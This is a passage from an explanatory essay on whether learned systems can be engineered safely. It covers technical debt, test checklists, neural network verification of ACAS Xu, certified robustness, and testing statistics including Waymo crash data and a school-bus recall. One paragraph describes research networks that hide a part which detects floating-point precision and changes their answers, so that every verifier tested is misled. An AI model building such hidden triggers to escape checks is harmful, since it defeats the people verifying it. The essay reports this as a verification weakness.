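They have also explained some of what happens during training. At each step, the computer moves the parameters downhill by the slope of the loss times a number η, the learning rate. If the loss for a single parameter θ is ½sθ², where the sharpness s measures how strongly the loss curves, then the slope is sθ and one step moves the parameter from θ to (1 − ηs)θ. When s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and training should break down. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when networks train on all their data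 at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays close to it. Theorists have since explained that the overshooting pushes the parameters towards regions of lower sharpness, which keeps training from breaking down.

Simon and colleagues are optimistic, but they call current understanding "primitive" and say that theory plays little part in everyday practice. Huang and Deng (2026) likewise write in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that success has "far outpaced" understanding. The emerging theory also has a limitation for safety, because its developers seek accurate predictions of average behaviour, not strict limits on the worst case. A scaling law might predict how much the crossroads camera's average loss would fall with twice as many pictures, but not that the camera would miss motorcycles at dusk.

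### Building a discipline

Some AI researchers wanted to borrow from conventional engineering. In October 2015, two years before Parnas's column appeared in the same magazine, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz published *Rise of Concerns about AI*, which listed five classes of risk, with programming errors first. Dietterich was president of the field's main professional association, and Horvitz ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) noted that engineers carefully test and validate the software in autopilots and spacecraft, and wrote that "Similar practices must be applied to AI systems." But they described guaranteeing the behaviour of learned systems, and getting good behaviour in unforeseen situations, as open technical challenges.

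Engineers at Google found that learned systems were quick to build but expensive to maintain. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) attributed this to technical debt, the programmers' term for future work created by taking a shortcut now. The learned model is only a small part of such a system. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) reports Sculley's estimate that as much as 95 per cent of the code in a mature system may just connect other pieces together.

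Several kinds of debt could build up at the crossroads:

- **Entanglement.** The developers add a temperature reading as a new input and retrain the network. Every other parameter may change too, so they have to test everything again. Sculley and colleagues' name for this is "Changing Anything Changes Everything".
- **Correction cascades.** The camera does badly in fog, so the developers add a small second model that corrects its answers. When they later improve the first model, the second one "corrects" mistakes that no longer happen.
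- **Undeclared consumers.** Another city department starts using the camera's output to time a pedestrian signal, without telling anyone. The developers then move the cut-off to reduce false alarms and change the pedestrian signal without knowing it.

More than ten years later, *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) still lists entanglement and correction cascades among more than thirty kinds of debt.

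Sculley and other Google engineers then wrote *The ML Test Score* (Breck et al., 2017), a checklist of 28 tests in four groups. The table gives one test from each group and a way to apply it to the camera.

| Group | Sample test | At the crossroads |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A written schema states what each input should look like | Reject pictures that are black or the wrong size |
| Model | Quality is good enough on every important part of the data | Count misses separately for motorcycles, dusk and snow |
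| Infrastructure | The team can quickly go back to an earlier model | Restore last month's network if the new one does badly |
| Monitoring | Quality has not fallen on live data | Compare the camera each week with a wire loop in the road |

A team gets half a point for carrying out a test by hand and recording the result, and a full point for automating it. Its final score is the lowest of its four group totals, so a team with full marks for data, model and infrastructure but no monitoring scores zero. This rule is sensible for safety because good work in one area can't make up for neglect in another. But the score measures how thoroughly a team checks its system, not how often the system fails. The team itself decides what quality is "good enough" and which parts of the data are important.

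Researchers have also proposed standard documents. A datasheet records who collected a dataset, how, and why. A model card states what a model is for and how well it performs, ideally with separate results for different groups and conditions. Parnas had complained that AI developers don't document where their programs apply. A good model card documents this, at least for the conditions someone has tested.

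It is harder to find out how many teams work this way. International standards for the life cycle and quality of AI systems appeared in 2023, and *Teaching Machine Learning to Software Engineers* (2026) includes monitoring and rollback among the common practices that a course should cover. In a survey for *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025), 63 per cent of practitioners said that acceptable tests should exercise at least 70 per cent of a project's code, but this doesn't show how much their own tests exercised. One practitioner said that testing in machine learning is hard and "people will opt not to do it if they can". For *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Ximenes and Alves asked nine experienced professionals to assess 34 problems that might create debt in machine learning code. The list fell to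 30 after their discussions, and they considered 24 of those highly relevant. This suggests that the problems are familiar, though nine people are too few to show how common they are.

### Did teams throw out too much?

Kroll and colleagues think machine learning should never have needed a separate discipline. They argue that people assumed it was an entirely new kind of software engineering, and that this led to "widespread abandonment" of requirements engineering, the work of finding out and writing down what a system must do. Their title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about cars, and refers to AUC, a common score for classifiers. The 63 per cent for Epic's sepsis program was an AUC.

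They support this claim by citing earlier papers and do not measure how many teams gave it up. Other evidence is consistent with the claim. Habiba, Haug and colleagues (2024), in *How mature is requirements engineering for AI-based systems?*, reviewed 126 studies and found that specifying requirements was among the most common difficulties. They also report that data scientists now often set the high-level requirements, which can put data quality ahead of users' needs.

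Kroll and colleagues give the example of an American healthcare program that chose patients for extra care by using the cost of their treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients spend less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its developers had been worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. In terms of D, S ⊢ R, the mistake was in the domain knowledge D, which included the false assumption that spending reflects illness. A program could predict costs perfectly, with an excellent AUC, and still make this mistake. A requirements engineer might have caught it by asking what the cost figure was supposed to represent.

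Kroll and colleagues also warn that documentation, though necessary, can turn into an expensive ritual if nobody uses it to make decisions. The same applies to the test score, since a low score protects no one if managers release the product anyway.

This is consistent with Berry, who also wants engineers to study the context thoroughly. Even if a team cannot define a vehicle in pixels, it can and should still write down that cars must not collide, which of the camera's mistakes could cause a collision, and what the team assumes about drivers.

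Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running, as a model for AI. Its main tool is the error budget. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9 per cent of the time, the service can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the engineers can hold back new features until it is reliable again. Kroll and colleagues think this works because managers commit themselves before they are under pressure to release something. They also note that an internet company can accept some failures, while safety engineers try to prevent the harmful ones altogether. A city that wanted an error budget for its camera would therefore have to count missed vehicles, including those that the all-red interval had protected, and agree beforehand how many would make it switch the camera off.

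## Can a neural network be proved correct?

For some networks, engineers can prove in advance that a particular kind of failure will never happen, whereas an error budget counts failures after they happen. A network whose weights no longer change is a fixed formula, so a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Parnas's argument depends on the finished program being too large for anyone to check, so it matters how much these proofs can cover.

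A claim about a network needs a region D of inputs and a property P of the output. To prove it, someone has to show that

for every x in D, f_θ(x) satisfies P

At the crossroads, D could contain every picture that differs from a given picture of a motorcycle by at most one brightness level in each pixel, and P could be that the network answers "occupied". Testing can't establish that P holds for every picture in D, because if the picture has 100,000 pixels, D contains 3^100,000 pictures, a number with about 47,700 digits.

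Programs that try to decide such claims are called verifiers. A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". If the claim is false, there is a counterexample, an input in D whose output breaks P. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions of soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if every claim it labels true is true, and complete if it labels every true claim true. A verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound, and one that always returns "true" is complete, so a useful verifier needs a good degree of both properties.

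### Why it is hard

Most of the arithmetic in a network is easy to reason about, because it only multiplies numbers by fixed weights and adds them up. The difficulty comes from the non-linear steps in between. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The unit is "on" in the first case and "off" in the second.

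If someone knew which units were on, each ReLU would become either z or 0, and the whole network would become a linear formula. Linear programming, a standard method for solving sets of linear inequalities, could then quickly prove or disprove the claim. But different inputs switch on different units, and n units have up to 2^n on-off combinations, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

A better method is unlikely to avoid this in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems with no known fast general solution. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them.

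The proof builds a logic puzzle out of ReLUs. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − x computes "not x", and

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

computes "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". If at least one of the three is 1, the bracket is zero or negative, the ReLU gives 0 and the result is 1. If all three are 0, the result is 0. A network can compute many such conditions side by side and add up the results. Anyone who could always decide quickly whether the sum can reach the number of conditions could also decide quickly whether the puzzle has a solution, and nobody knows how to do that for large puzzles of this type. The original proof had gone wrong by admitting some inputs between 0 and 1, which satisfied the network without solving the puzzle.

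Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They also showed that it becomes manageable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. But NP-completeness describes the worst case, and verifiers often do much better on the networks people train.

### A proof by hand

Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs,

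y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

for x from 0 to 1, and try to prove that y ≤ 1.5. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each step from the range of the one before.

| Step | x from 0 to 1 | x from 0 to 0.5 | x from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x − 1 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
| ReLU(2x − 1) | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 − 2x | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |
| ReLU(1 − 2x) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
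| y | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

For the whole range of x, interval arithmetic gives only y ≤ 2, which is true but too weak, because it doesn't account for both units receiving the same x. The first unit reaches 1 only when x is 1, and the second only when x is 0, so they can't both reach 1 at once. If we split the range at 0.5, interval arithmetic gives y ≤ 1 on each half, which proves the claim.

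Carrying ranges through a network like this is called bound propagation, and splitting a problem whenever the bounds are too weak is called branch and bound. A verifier can stop splitting a piece once its bounds are good enough, so it may need to check only a tiny fraction of the 2^n combinations.

With better bounds, a verifier needs fewer splits. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Substituting 2x − 1 for z gives a bound of x, and substituting 1 − 2x gives 1 − x. Because both bounds are written in terms of x, it cancels when they are added, leaving exactly 1. This proves the claim without any splitting. The best current verifiers combine straight-line bounds with branch and bound, and run many pieces at once on graphics processors.

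Disproving a claim can be much easier than proving it. A single input, x = 0, refutes "y ≤ 0.9" because it gives y = 1. Many verifiers therefore first search for a counterexample and attempt a proof only if they find none.

### Collision avoidance in three megabytes

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them how to avoid it. Its planned successor is ACAS X, and the version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, also advises turns. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation beforehand and stored it in a table.

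The raw results for the ACAS Xu table take up hundreds of gigabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Even a version of the table about 180 times smaller needs more than 2 gigabytes, but a current flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table, which together fit into 3 megabytes.

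Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It then scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Each of the 45 networks covers a different combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

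These networks are unusually well suited to proof. Their inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "the intruder is close and directly ahead" as a few inequalities, and the table provides a precise specification. Testers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in situations between the ones they simulated.

Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier called Reluplex and applied it to ten properties. Reluplex extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming. It allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a unit into its "on" and "off" cases only if it has to repair that unit repeatedly. The table gives seven of the ten properties.

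| Situation | Property | Result in 2017 | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| Much the same | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | False for 35 of 36 networks | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
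| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for one network | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | False for one network | 11 hours |

Reluplex also proved the remaining three, which took about 83 hours.

The two properties were false for different reasons. The networks tended strongly to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they could rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the intruder was far away. The researchers judged this acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. The counterexample to the "weak left" property was an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

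The same ten properties are now a standard exercise. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of property and network within the limit of 116 seconds each. The overall winner usually took about two seconds or less. The first property holds for all 45 networks. The property about strong turns, on which Reluplex had run out of time, is false. The winner found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds, so an engineer in 2017 would have been wrong to read the lack of one as a good sign.

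Even if all ten properties were true, they wouldn't show that aircraft avoid each other. They describe the advice, which belongs to the specification S. The requirement R is about collisions and also depends on how the aircraft move when they follow the advice, which Katz and colleagues left to future work. The ten properties also don't establish that a network agrees with the whole table, so Christensen and colleagues add a small lookup table for the inputs where it doesn't.

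### What verifiers can do in 2026

Thirteen verifiers entered the 2026 competition. Its main track had 3,373 claims about 467 networks, which ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the claims, or 94 per cent. It proved 1,982 and found counterexamples to the other 1,182.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Claims | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
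| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Filters for sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGG-16, which names objects in photographs | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Object recognition in very small pictures | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | 200 | 62% |

The overall figure of 94 per cent depends heavily on the choice of claims. Nearly a third of them concern the tiny sentence filters, and without those the winner's share falls to 91 per cent. On the other hand, the people who proposed some of the picture benchmarks had removed the easy claims.

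How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The winner did far better on VGG-16 than on transformers with about 1/2,000 as many parameters. If a claim allows only one pixel to change, as some of those about VGG-16 did, most units will probably stay on or stay off throughout the region, which leaves few units to split. Transformers also contain steps that are more complicated than ReLUs and harder to bound.

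The traffic sign networks did worst. The claims were that a network would still recognise a sign after the brightness of its pixels changed by between 1 and 15 levels. The winner found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 claims, and no verifier proved any of the 45.

Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs too. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, largely because of a late bug in the part that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and the winner gave one. Vibecheck settled 3,108 claims and came second without giving any. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

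These counts probably miss some mistakes. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no equally simple check for "true". For most claims, nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so the organisers accept "true" unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample. A verifier called ACT answered "true" to all 200 claims about the vision transformers, while the winner could prove only 123. ACT may be better at these networks, or some of its answers may be wrong. The benchmark can't show which, because its creators had removed nearly all the pictures for which they could find a counterexample. Some other benchmarks have known answers, which makes such errors easier to catch. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

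### How much accuracy can anyone certify?

Researchers often summarise these proofs as certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change up to a given size would alter the answer. Ordinary training produces networks with low certified accuracy, so developers use special training methods that tighten the bounds. The table shows results for three networks that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art. CIFAR-10 contains very small pictures of ten kinds of object, and TinyImageNet has 200 kinds.

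| Pictures | Largest change to each pixel, in brightness levels out of 255 | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Developers give up a good deal of ordinary accuracy to make these guarantees possible, since networks trained without regard to proof get well over 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures right. Certification also takes a lot of computing. Across six networks of this kind, 5 per cent of the checks were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

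Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. If someone changes the picture slightly, the vote can shift only a little, because the possible noisy copies of the new picture overlap heavily with those of the old one. The method doesn't require analysing the network's insides.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how little in 2019. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer gets a share p of the votes. Then no change smaller than

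R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a bell curve lies below. For example, if σ is 0.25 and p is 97.7 per cent, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and R is 0.5. The size of a change means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

This method works for networks of any size and design. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent accuracy on ImageNet photographs against changes of size 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent by first cleaning up the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates pictures by removing noise. However, a change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, alters each value by only about a third of one brightness level.

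The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can calculate p exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a one in 1,000 chance that a certificate was wrong. A crossroads camera that takes ten pictures a second would have to run its network a million times a second to certify them all this way. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the city would have to install the whole voting system, not just the network.

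### The arithmetic of real machines

Nearly all verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 0 because the format rounds 16,777,217 to 16,777,216. The more precise 64-bit format gives 1. The order of the additions can also change the result, and parallel hardware may vary that order from one run to the next.

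These differences are usually tiny and can invalidate a proof only when the output is very close to the limit. But Szász and colleagues showed that someone can exploit them. They built networks with a hidden part that detects the precision or the order of the additions, and changes the network's answers when they match what the designer chose. The network behaves well in real-number arithmetic, so a correct proof about that version doesn't show how the network will behave on the machine that runs it. These networks misled every verifier they tested. A developer is unlikely to build such a network by accident, but a city that buys a network from a supplier can't use a standard verifier to rule out a hidden part like this.

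Rounding has also complicated the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke a claim's limits, so one verifier could prove a claim while another "refuted" it, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie strictly within the limits and ran the network themselves in a fixed software environment.

Engineers can instead verify the code that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 examples of neural network code, with known correct answers, for testing tools that do this. Engineers can also run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, which lets them bound the rounding error and include it in the proof.

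### What a proof about pictures covers

Someone still has to write down the region D and the property P, and better arithmetic doesn't help with that. For the crossroads camera, we need to prove that the network outputs "occupied" for every picture containing a vehicle. A verifier can't start without a definition of "picture containing a vehicle" in terms of pixels, which nobody can write.

Researchers therefore prove robustness instead, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer much. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces the interest in this property to a paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who found that even the most accurate networks lacked it. Proving robustness doesn't require a definition of a vehicle. A person labels one picture, and the proof extends that label to almost identical pictures. But if the property is only that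 the network's answer stays the same, a verifier can prove the network robust even if it misses a motorcycle in all of those pictures.

These proofs protect against an attacker who makes tiny changes to pictures that have already been checked. They don't cover new scenes, such as one in fog or one with a motorcycle that looks unlike any in those pictures. Some researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes, but the range of changes covered remains small. One benchmark in the competition covers camera movements, and its examples are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre and a turn of a four-thousandth of a degree.

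Another approach is to put a second network in front of the first to generate its images. In one benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The generator produces each image from the aircraft's position and angle plus two numbers for the surroundings, so a verifier has to deal with only four inputs and can cover large regions. But the proof applies only to images the generator can produce. The domain knowledge D must therefore include the assumption that the generator can produce everything a real camera would capture, and people have to confirm this by observation.

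When a network has only a few inputs, a proof can cover all of them. The competition also includes controllers for systems described by two to six numbers, and each claim about these controllers covers every state within set limits. The winner showed that six of the 12 claims were true and six were false. The city could have its traffic-light controller verified in a similar way, because it has only a few inputs. For the camera, the city would have to collect new pictures and count how many vehicles the network misses.

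## Can testing and use show that a learned system is safe enough?

If the city watches its crossroads camera for a month and sees no missed vehicles, it knows little about how good the camera is. A camera that misses one vehicle a year has a 92 per cent chance of missing none in a given month. Engineers can calculate how long a clean record must be to rule out a given failure rate, and for the strictest targets it is far longer than anyone can test.

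### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of p failures an hour, where p is small. Its chance of surviving one hour is about 1 − p, so its chance of surviving n independent hours is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If that chance is only 5 per cent, n clean hours would be a surprising result for a system that fails at rate p or worse. Engineers can then say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below p. Setting e^(−np) equal to 1/20 gives

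n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

This is practical for a modest target. If a railway signal is allowed to wrongly show "stop" once in 10,000 hours, the test needs 30,000 hours without a failure, which ten signals accumulate in about four months. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the test gets longer.

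In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure. At a target rate of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, the average wait was over a million years with one computer on test and 114 years with 10,000.

They also examined an obvious shortcut, in which programmers record how much the failure rate drops after each bug is fixed and extrapolate the trend to bugs they have not found yet. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth, roughly a fourfold improvement each time. On that trend, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But each bug is rarer than the one before, and at ten inputs a second, the 23rd alone would take about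 340,000 years to appear.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system makes only one decision a day and testers can run each decision in a tenth of a second, testing takes about 16 months. This exception doesn't apply to flight controls, which process ten or more inputs every second.

This arithmetic applies to conventional software as much as to neural networks, because chance also determines when a design error in hand-written code causes a failure. Airlines can use software without a billion hours of testing because its developers offer other evidence, such as traced requirements and reviewed code. A learned component usually comes with less of that evidence, so its makers have to rely more on testing, even though testing is least able to confirm failure rates this low.

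### What engineers believed beforehand

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same limit from another direction. Suppose an observer starts out with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally plausible. After t clean hours, the observer gives each rate λ a weight proportional to e^(−λt). Averaged over those weights, the chance of surviving another t hours is

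t/(t + t) = 1/2

If all we know about a system is that it has run for a thousand hours without failing, it has a 50% chance of running another thousand hours without failing.

People usually know more about a self-driving car than how many miles it has driven without an accident. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher objected to reasoning that ignores this other knowledge. Nobody would develop such a car without taking many precautions first, so he and his colleagues asked how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify.

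Operation without failure can add a lot of confidence or almost none, depending on how often a remaining fault would cause a failure. Suppose the designers are 90 per cent sure they have removed every dangerous fault, and that any remaining fault would cause a failure about once in 10,000 hours. After 50,000 hours without a failure, their doubt falls from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. If the remaining fault would cause a failure only once in a million hours, the same record reduces their doubt only to 9.6 per cent. Testing is good at exposing bad systems but does little to distinguish very good systems from merely good ones, for which the designers still depend on their original reasons for confidence.

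### How far must a car drive?

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the rule to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. The US fatality rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. This would show only that the cars were no worse than average. Other comparisons needed hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

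Ten years later, one company has driven almost that far. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles in driverless taxis in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are derived from the published differences between the two. The intervals come from a standard calculation on those counts, which treats the human rate as exact.

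| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers, expected | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| An airbag inflating in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The reduction varies greatly with the type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Waymo | Human drivers, expected | Reduction |
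|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |
| Single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those involving human drivers. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so these totals don't show how often its car was hit from behind.

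The newest journal paper behind these figures, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025), compared eleven types of crash over 56.7 million miles. According to Waymo's summary, injury crashes were 96 per cent rarer at intersections, 92 per cent rarer with pedestrians, and 82 per cent rarer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. The results have barely changed since, although the distance is now nearly five times as great. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage data because it compares the mix of crash types among all American operators of driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. This method can't measure how often anyone crashes, but its results match Kusano and colleagues' finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes have fallen most.

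Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the comparison counts human drivers' crashes regardless of fault, so it has to count Waymo's the same way. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

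### Is the human baseline fair?

Everything in those tables depends on the column for human drivers, which Waymo had to estimate. It started with police reports and local traffic counts for ordinary passenger vehicles, excluding freeways, and then made two large adjustments.

The first adjustment is for unreported crashes. Driverless operators must report even trivial contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, but NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human injury crash rate by nearly half. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent. Waymo does not make this adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags.

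The second adjustment is for location. Waymo's cars spend much of their time in dense districts, where people crash more, so Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. The resulting baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. It is approximate, since the traffic counts are annual averages and can't be matched to the time of day. But the baseline would have to be more than five times too high to cancel the whole reduction in injury crashes.

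It is harder to decide which human drivers to compare Waymo with. The baseline includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and people in old cars, and a passenger might reasonably expect a robot taxi to be safer than a sober professional. Waymo concedes that it can't make that comparison, because nobody publishes how many miles sober drivers or taxi drivers cover. But if half of the 58 expected serious crashes involved impaired or distracted drivers, and all of those were left out, Waymo's three crashes would still be about 90 per cent below the remaining 29.

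Insurance claims offer a partial check on how much older cars affect the comparison between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92 per cent less frequent than for drivers in general and 90 per cent less frequent than for drivers of recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent either.

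*Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts who object that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. This limits where the results apply, but it doesn't undermine them on those streets, because Waymo's cars were compared with human drivers in the same areas. Waymo publishes the crash identifiers and mileage, so outsiders can repeat its calculations.

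There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have. But this evidence is averaged over past versions of the software on city streets, and people also want to know how safe the cars will be with next month's software and on other roads.

### An update that taught the cars to pass school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a Waymo slowed for such a bus and then drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop sign. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software could treat a car waiting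 for a school bus as blocking the bus and direct it to move.

The fault appeared only when the new predictions were combined with the old feature. Google's engineers had warned about this kind of entanglement in learned systems. Waymo identified 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. It recalled all 3,067 affected vehicles to replace their software and had finished by 17 November.

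Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed its fix. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

At least one later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped correctly on 12 January and sent a remote worker a query about whether a school bus with active signals was in view. The worker, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed it.

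None of these events would appear in the crash tables, because nobody was hit. The comparison also pools every software version Waymo has used. Waymo defends this by pointing out that researchers routinely group different makers' products to measure the effect of a technology such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the average benefit so far, but it provides weaker evidence about a new release, which would count as a new system under the National Research Council's rule.

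Waymo's cars covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. If a new release caused no serious injuries, it would take about 14 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was better than the human baseline on that measure. The fleet drives that in under four weeks. For deaths, the 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and the company would have replaced the software long before then. Earlier releases also provide some evidence about a new one, since most of the code and training may be unchanged and the developers' past work is some indication of how careful they are. But the school bus fault came from the same developers and the same process as the excellent crash record.

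### New roads

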